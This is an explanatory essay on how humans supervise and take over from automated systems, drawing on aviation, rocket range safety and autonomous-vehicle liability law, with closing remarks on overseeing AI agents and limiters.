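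Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one engine slowly loses power, an autopilot may hold the aircraft straight until it can't move the controls any further, and the pilot then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to fly.

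Operators can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one. If engineers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, operators also have little basis for overruling it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

Even if she is right about all this, automation could still make a system safer. Suppose an autopilot fails on 200 of 20,000 flights, and well-practiced pilots save 95 percent of them. Ten aircraft crash. A better autopilot fails on only two of the 20,000 flights, but the pilots are now so out of practice that they save only one. The airline still loses a tenth as many aircraft as before. But if it wrongly assumed that its pilots still saved 95 percent, it would expect one crash in 200,000 flights and get ten.

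### Do people notice when automation fails?

Bainbridge's paper was mostly reasoning, and other psychologists later measured some of the effects it described. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges for faults. They had to catch any fault the system missed.

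An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the method in detail. The experiment had 24 participants, and 16 faults occurred in each ten-minute period. For half of the participants, the automatic system caught the same number of faults in every period, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

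People whose automation kept changing soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Those with steady automation did much worse, and it made no significant difference whether their system caught 14 faults or 9. The experimenters turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes. Those used to steady automation improved, but still did worse than the others.

The 1993 experiments also included people whose only task was monitoring, and they detected failures very well. This suggests that the others missed faults because they had turned their attention to steering and fuel, not because they couldn't watch a gauge. The result doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since no session lasted longer than that.

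The participants were not pilots, and their automation failed far more often than an airliner's. But according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, experts also become complacent, and simple practice doesn't get rid of the problem.

In 1972, the pilots of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed in a cockpit light that they did not notice the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. The aircraft descended slowly and crashed in the Florida Everglades.

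### Losing track of the situation

A person who notices a failure still has to understand it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and being able to think ahead. This definition comes from Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, who tested how automation affects awareness in 1995. They gave people an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists, to help with navigation decisions, and then made it fail. People with less awareness took longer to decide what to do, and how much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

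A more recent experiment had a similar result, but its measure of awareness was weak. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people play a surveillance analyst on an aircraft flown by an automated pilot. In the basic version, the analyst had to redirect the aircraft around armed ships. In the advanced version, the automated pilot avoided them by itself. When there were many ships, 70.3 percent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation in the basic version, compared with 44.4 percent in the advanced one. But participants had to say how many red targets had appeared in the basic version, and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships in the advanced one, so some of the gap may only be due to the advanced version having a harder question.

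The advanced version also failed a few times because it couldn't find a safe route. It gave no warning and kept flying toward the armed ships, and the aircraft took damage when participants didn't step in. Even so, the aircraft generally took less damage with the advanced version than with the basic one.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they ever practiced without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot which control movements to make.

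The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived well. They sometimes strayed from the assigned speed or altitude, but they could still read the instruments and fly by hand. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that normally navigates, only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

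The experimenters then disabled the automatic warnings and introduced faults in the instruments. When they blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading in the cockpit, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

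Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for these pilots, so the experiment can't show that the pilots' skills had declined. It was also harder than a real flight, because the experimenters had told the co-pilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which could mean that inattention lets skills fade or that less capable pilots daydream more.

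### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night at 35,000 feet, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

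The aircraft could still fly normally. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, they would have been safe for the minute or so it took the readings to recover. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but he kept pulling back for most of the way down. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't work out what was happening either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

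All three of Bainbridge's problems with taking over were present. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The co-pilots had been supervising a quiet cruise, and had to work out what was wrong while already flying by hand.

Fading skill can't fully explain the crash, because the aircraft also gave the pilots misleading cues. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. At times the flight director also displayed commands to raise the nose. A sensor fault also produced misleading cues in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice before 2009 and landed safely, so the crash wasn't inevitable. In Casner's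 simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, even though all but one had followed the false airspeed reading until then.

The automation had also handed over a job it could probably have done, since holding the nose and the power steady for a minute does not require human judgment.

### Two crews that coped

In January of the same year, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls and landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

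The checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at a much higher altitude, and the crew had time for only part of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist told him to, which kept the flight computers fully powered. US investigators later had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator. Some reached a runway by turning back immediately, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds for recognizing the problem and deciding what to do failed.

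The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had more time. In November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and the fragments cut through wiring and damaged the fuel and hydraulic systems. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two senior captains who were there to carry out checks. They spent about 50 minutes working through dozens of computer messages, tested how the damaged aircraft handled, and landed safely with all 469 people on board.

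These two emergencies began during the climb, when pilots are attentive and know where they are and what the aircraft is doing. The failures were obvious, the flight instruments remained reliable, and the computers still helped both crews control their aircraft. The Qantas pilots could share the work and had time to test their conclusions. Sullenberger had very little time, but his problem was easier to understand because his aircraft was gliding and he needed somewhere to land. His first officer had recently finished training on the A320, which helped him find the right checklist quickly.

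Three famous flights don't show how often takeovers succeed. The US Airways and Qantas pilots acted well after years of routine automated flying, so a career spent with automation doesn't by itself make a pilot useless in an emergency. But their success is weak evidence that a pilot could diagnose a subtle fault after hours of watching.

### Skill loss among people working with AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures that doctors did without the AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000 after the AI was introduced.

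However, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that this was an observational study, so it can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patients or other conditions. The doctors may have remembered how to find adenomas but searched less carefully once they were used to having help.

AI can also prevent people from gaining a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored lower on a test afterwards, though those who asked it for explanations could still learn a lot. This is a concern for new staff, who may later have to check AI-written code without having written much themselves.

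*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks. An agent may ask for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests. Even experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Most of this evidence shows inattention and misplaced trust, which need different remedies from lost skill because an expert can start being more careful but can't quickly relearn forgotten skills.

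Organizations may also deliberately let skills fade. In a mathematical model by Gan and Gan, an organization chooses how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice while an automatic checker also looks for errors. A better checker leaves fewer errors for reviewers to find, so practice is worth less. In their numerical example, reviewers and the best checker together find 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but reviewers alone find only 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.

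The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* goes further and concludes that the risk of failed oversight rises with AI's capability. That may be true of the human backup, but it doesn't follow for the whole system. Even if the reviewers in Gan and Gan's example didn't improve during an outage, the organization with the best checker would find more errors overall unless the checker was unavailable about 19 percent of the time or more. The best checker is still the wrong choice if the worst errors occur during outages, whether by chance or because somebody timed them that way.

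### Practice, simulators, shared work and planted failures

Regulators mostly rely on practice. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand during normal operations and training, because constant use of automation doesn't maintain manual skills. It repeated this advice in a 2022 circular on managing an aircraft's flight path. Between those two dates, government auditors found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

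The binding rule is narrower. It requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. This mainly maintains the hand-eye skills that Casner found last longest. Navigation and diagnosis fade faster, and a pilot can make three good landings without practicing either much.

US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. According to Gan and Gan, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or do 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. They also practice specified abnormal events and take an operating test every year.

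An organization can't wait for a failure before it starts training, either. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes effect only in the fourth period. After three periods they have 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the skill they started with, so they need to start with about 37 percent more than the job requires.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting drop in performance when people took over again. This result is encouraging, but ten-minute intervals are too short to test whether people forget a skill over years.

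Simulators let people practice emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to practice in reality. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator could teach people how a process behaves, but that they needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Some airline training seems not to have done this. Pilots who told Casner and colleagues that they practiced handling puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faulty instruments than pilots who didn't, perhaps because they had practiced only a few familiar failures.

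Sharing the work keeps the person involved throughout. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people in a simulated control task recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. But carrying out actions was also where the automation helped most while everything was working, so sharing that work gives up some of the benefit. Bainbridge also describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions as well.

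Planted errors test whether people are still paying attention. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid most of that problem if the software immediately removes each one and tells the person it was a test.

It takes a fairly large number of planted errors to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Planted errors are also ones that somebody foresaw, so these tests don't directly measure how well people handle unforeseen errors, which is what the adaptability argument depends on.

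### When can a backup adapt?

The X-15 and Mercury records support the adaptability argument only for people who were ready to act. A backup can be equally ready, but the system has to make that possible. The failure must be obvious, or another device must detect it reliably. The person needs instruments and controls that the same fault has not disabled, and enough time to work out what is happening. The person must also have recently practiced both steering and diagnosing problems, including unfamiliar ones.

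An airline or plant could test whether its human backups can do the job by making the automation fail without warning in a simulator, several hours into a quiet shift. It would have to count both the failures people handled successfully and the times they wrongly overrode automation that was working.

Some failures, such as those in some nuclear reactors, develop within seconds and leave even a well-trained person no time to respond. Bainbridge thought designers had to provide a reliable automatic response to these failures, whatever it cost. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

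## Where have engineers already given the machine the last word?

Engineers have automated the response to several fast-moving aerospace emergencies, as Bainbridge called for, and in a few cases the machine's decision stands even if a person on the scene would choose differently. Most of these systems have good records. The worst exception is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a faulty automatic function led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

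### Destroying a stray rocket

A rocket that veers toward a town has to be destroyed in flight, and for decades an officer on the ground did this. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* describes how the officer compared the rocket's path with its planned trajectory and with protected zones. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent a command that dispersed its propellants, so it lost thrust and the debris fell in a controlled area.

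The officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, because the command took time to send, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. A rocket moving at 2 kilometers per second covers 5 kilometers in that time. People can also end a flight needlessly. In May 2017, safety officials terminated the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after launch because they had lost its tracking data. The company later found that a contractor had misconfigured ground equipment and that the rocket had been flying normally.

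An autonomous flight safety system lets computers on the rocket decide whether to destroy it. Simpson, Bull and Zoerner (2007) describe an early NASA design in *Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)*. Redundant processors check data from satellite navigation and inertial sensors against rules that range safety officials have written in advance. A typical rule concerns where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket moving forward at 500 meters per second that would take 150 seconds to fall would land 75 kilometers ahead. If that point crosses a line that officials have drawn around a city, the computer fires the destruct charges without anyone's approval.

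Safety was only part of the reason for the change. The computers respond faster and work better beyond the horizon, but Patrick Space Force Base's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* also stresses cheaper and more frequent launches. A Falcon 9 made the first launch with the new system in February 2017, and the head of Space Command expected later launches to need fewer radars (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*). The old method required a roomful of people, and the military estimated that it could free 13 of them once every launch company had switched (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*).

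The best-known failure of an automated destruct system came in April 2023, when SpaceX's first full Starship lost control. The onboard system fired its charges, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds. The charges were too weak, so a human officer firing them would have had the same problem.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Avoiding a collision is harder, because two aircraft have to do different things at the same moment. Airliners carry TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which gets the altitude and distance of nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. It then estimates how long they have:

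time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

At high altitude, TCAS warns the crew 48 seconds before closest approach and issues an instruction at 35 seconds, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German report on the collision at Überlingen. At 35 seconds, two aircraft closing at 0.2 nautical miles per second are 7 nautical miles apart. Their TCAS units coordinate so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

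On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. It had also disabled his direct phone lines until a minute before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him eleven times.

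The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A spare pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

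| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, following TCAS | Descends, following TCAS | They miss |
| Descends, following the controller | Stays level | They miss |
| Descends, following the controller | Descends, following TCAS | They collide |

The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. Either authority alone would therefore have worked, and the danger came from having two with no agreed ranking. Ranking TCAS first made sense because it reached both cockpits at once, whereas the controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until his radar screen updated, 16 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

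The Tupolev's operating manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, and international guidance left pilots free to use their best judgment. US rules already put TCAS first, which is why the pilot and writer James Albright thinks Americans were unfair to blame the Russian crew. His *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) also describes an earlier warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in almost identical circumstances.

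Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. International rules now require this. The investigators wrote that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Their argument relies more on TCAS's information than on its intelligence, since at night neither crew could judge the other's path well by eye.

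TCAS still depends on the other aircraft's transponder. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting collided with an airliner over Brazil. Neither crew had received a warning, and all 154 people on the airliner died.

### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

Most airline crews carry out TCAS instructions by hand, but a fighter pilot who has passed out in a hard turn can't follow instructions. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, therefore flies the escape maneuver itself. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override the system but doesn't have to trigger it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article.

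Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so the designers made it wait until the last moment. Engineers can calculate that moment. In a simplified pull-up at constant speed:

height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ a

Here v is the speed, γ is the dive angle, and a is the acceleration that bends the path upward. At 250 meters per second and an acceleration of 40 meters per second squared, the aircraft loses about 210 meters of altitude pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 780 meters pulling out of a 60-degree dive.

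Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force tested the system on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 560 pull-ups. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since the system entered service in 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, but these rescues are easier to judge than most. One of the pilots had lost consciousness during a training maneuver, so he could not have pulled up himself (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*).

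Flying into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses but 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The share of deaths is probably higher because pilots who don't know they are about to crash don't eject. Auto GCAS reverses the arrangement that worried Bainbridge. The pilot does the flying and stays in practice, and the machine is the backup, a job people do less reliably when they get bored.

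### Hard limits and soft limits

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can therefore block a command. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, and its computers stop the nose from rising far enough to stall the wings, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing's 777 and 787 use soft limits, where the controls get heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

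Hard limits let a pilot react instantly. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest safe climb without worrying about a stall. Supporters of soft limits answer that a pilot may need to damage the aircraft to save it. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific with a pull of about five times gravity, which bent the wings. An Airbus would have limited the pull to half that, though it would also have resisted the roll that led to the dive.

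During Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson, the flight-control limits on his A320 let him fly slowly without stalling, but in the last seconds they also kept the nose lower than he commanded, and the aircraft hit the water harder than he wanted. The two manufacturers' accident records differ for too many other reasons to show which approach is safer.

Hard limits are also only as reliable as their sensors. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze in the same position on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed, rejected the correct one and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew had to pull back continuously to hold it level until they switched off one of the air data units, which removed the hard limits. Having three sensors did not protect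 the aircraft from a common-mode failure, but the crew had height, time and a way to disconnect the limits.

### A light aircraft lands itself

Many light aircraft have a single pilot, so passengers have nobody else to land the plane if the pilot collapses. Garmin's emergency Autoland, certified in 2020, takes over if a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport, broadcasts the landing plan by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

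Autoland was first used in an emergency on December 20, 2025, near Denver, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet and Autoland switched itself on, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, as ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports. Both pilots were conscious, though some people at first assumed they had passed out. They chose to let the system continue because the flying conditions were complicated, and the aircraft landed safely.

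The landing shows that Autoland works outside tests, but not that it saved anyone, since the pilots might well have landed without it. They also kept the last word throughout, and Autoland would have had it only if nobody on board could fly.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when the nose was already high. To counteract this, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

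On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS responded by pushing the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it again with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

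Small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections add up quickly in this kind of loop. MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the aircraft is 2 degrees out of trim after four activations, and the pilot has to pull harder on the column to hold the nose up.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that drives the stabilizer, trimmed by hand and landed safely. So the pilots formally had the last word, and could at least sometimes use it in practice.

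Boeing's safety assessment assumed that any crew would easily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, correct it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". To check the assumption, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the accidents, that fault also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the right procedure while dealing with all these warnings.

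After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded crews of the procedure and left MCAS on the aircraft. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read 59 degrees higher than its twin. The crew apparently switched off the motor, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down and they could not trim it back. The flight data suggest that they then turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

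Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), compares the tanker with the MAX. The last column shows the changes that the FAA (2020) required before the MAX could fly again.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first delivered | 737 MAX since 2020 |
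|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One | Two |
| Activations | Once | Repeated | Once per high reading |
| Strength | Limited | Could add up until the pilots lost control | Always leaves the pilots enough control |
| Pulling back on the controls | Switches it off | Does not switch it off | Is enough to keep control |

The committee also found that Boeing had made MCAS, originally limited to 0.6 degrees, about four times as strong in 2016, late in development, when it extended the function to lower speeds. Boeing and the FAA share responsibility with others, including the shop that miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor.

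The FAA's new standard for the stabilizer required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The redesign therefore relied less on the pilots and included a monitor that automatically shuts down wrong stabilizer commands.

### What the successful systems have in common

MCAS had a narrow task, like Auto GCAS, so a narrow task is not enough to justify giving a machine the last word. A lack of time is not enough either. It was a good reason to automate rocket destruction because a computer could use those 2.5 seconds better than an officer. On the MAX, it was a reason against giving the machine the last word, because the pilots had only seconds to correct its mistakes.

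The automatic system needs a way to catch its own errors, which requires sensors that don't fail together. The Boeing 737 MAX did not compare its two airflow-angle sensors, and the Lufthansa A321 compared three but used the two that were wrong. Checking the angle against other measurements, such as speed and weight, can catch a fault that a third identical sensor would share.

A disconnect also has to leave people with something they can control. The Lufthansa crew got back an aircraft that flew normally, but the Ethiopian crew's aircraft was still forcing its nose down. People can't disconnect a rocket's destruct system in the final seconds, which is acceptable when the rocket is uncrewed and over the sea, because wrongly destroying it costs money, not lives. Crewed rockets need an escape system because destroying one could kill the crew.

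### Could an AI's general judgment qualify?

General AI judgment meets these conditions only in some cases. A computer network under attack may need a response within seconds, but a loan application or a treatment plan can usually wait for a person. Having people review thousands of them may be expensive, but cost is a different reason to automate than reaction time.

The task is also much harder to define. The designers of Auto GCAS could state their goal, to avoid hitting the ground without bothering the pilot, and then test one maneuver 1,670 times. Nobody can write a similar formula for whether a patient should have surgery. Much of the appeal of general AI is that it can handle requests nobody specified in advance.

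Independent checks are difficult because two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes, like two sensors frozen at the same angle. Giving the second system different information, such as a bank's own records instead of the applicant's documents, would probably help more than adding a third copy. Switching an AI off also does not undo what it has already done. If it has sent money or deleted files, the people who take over have to deal with the result, as the Ethiopian crew did.

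Engineers could give a machine the last word on narrower functions, such as disconnecting an infected computer from a network or blocking payments above a fixed amount. Rocket engineers have a guidance computer steer the rocket and a simpler, independent unit decide whether to destroy it. An AI developer could similarly let a capable model do the work and give a simple limiter the last word on stopping it, though the limiter could enforce only limits that someone had managed to write down.

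## Does someone at the controls have to be responsible?

A computer can make the final decision on whether to destroy a rocket, but nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison. The accountability argument is that a person therefore has to answer for what happens, and that the person at the controls is the natural choice.

### The pilot in command

Under US aviation law, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. The rule is in *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the June 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as necessary, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

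Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), airline captains are also responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and airplane. They have full authority over the other crew members, even in jobs they aren't certified to do themselves.

The rule combines authority during the flight with responsibility afterwards. The authority improves safety, because a crew with conflicting instructions needs to know whose decision counts. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen had no set order of priority between the controller and TCAS. Holding the same person responsible is fair as long as that person controls the aircraft. Automation weakens the link between responsibility and control. An Airbus captain, for example, is legally the final authority even when the computers block a command.

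The person responsible for a flight can be on the ground and can share that responsibility. US drone rules make a "remote pilot in command" responsible in almost the same words as the rule for pilots on board. At an airline, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for planning and releasing each flight.

People also want accountability to ensure that someone compensates victims, give people a reason to take care, help them learn from accidents, and show whom to blame. Having an operator helps with some of these more than others.

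### Paying the victims

After an accident on an international flight, passengers and their families usually don't have to prove that the pilot or anyone else made a mistake. The Montreal Convention (FCDO, 2004) makes the airline liable if the accident happened on board or while passengers were getting on or off. The airline can't exclude or limit its liability for damages up to a threshold, originally 100,000 special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The threshold rose to 151,880 on December 28, 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). That was about $202,500 at the exchange rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

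The airline also owes damages above the threshold unless it proves that neither it nor its staff was negligent, or that somebody else was entirely at fault. If a family proves losses of $500,000, the airline owes the first $202,500 whatever caused the crash, and the other $297,500 unless it proves one of these defenses. A passenger's own negligence can reduce both amounts, and courts can't add punitive damages.

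The first payment would work just as well on an aircraft with no pilot. The second is less certain, because an airline could argue that its software made the fatal decision and none of its staff were negligent. But the airline would have to prove it, and the families could question how it had chosen, tested and maintained the software. Governments could also remove the threshold, so that the airline always paid the whole loss.

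The UK has a similar arrangement for cars. A 2018 law confirmed that insurers compensate the victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*. After paying the victim, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Who can reduce the risk?

Liability makes people more careful only if they can do something about the danger. Suppose a software fault kills four people a year in a fleet of 100,000 self-driving cars, courts award $5 million for each death, and a repair would cost the manufacturer $10 million. If the manufacturer pays the damages, it owes $20 million a year, so making the repair would save it money after six months. If the owners pay instead, each faces an average cost of $200 a year and can't repair the software, so they can reduce the risk only by giving up their cars.

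The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places most duties on the company behind the system. Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping its driving safe and legal. If the car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, the government can order the company to fix the cause, compensate other road users and pay a penalty. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately.

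Someone may still be sitting in the driver's seat, and the Act calls this person the user-in-charge. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of the way the car drives itself, with a few exceptions:

| What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The company |
| The person ignores a demand to take over, and the car commits an offence after the time allowed | The person, unless the car failed to handle the lack of response safely as required |
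| The person takes over and then drives carelessly | The person |
| The person leaves the car where it has parked illegally | The person |
| The person tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't | The person |

These exceptions mostly cover things the person can control. The Act also makes some allowance for how badly people perform when they have to take over suddenly. The car must give them enough time to prepare and take over, keep driving safely meanwhile, and cope if they don't respond.

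A rich company might treat fines as a business expense, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The government can require a company to nominate someone responsible for its safety information. If the company then withholds information or gives false information, the nominated person also commits the offence, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who knowingly went along with it is guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 for an aggravated offence, which applies if somebody dies or is badly hurt in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about.

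Nobody yet knows whether this will make cars safer. Permits for automated passenger services came into force on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

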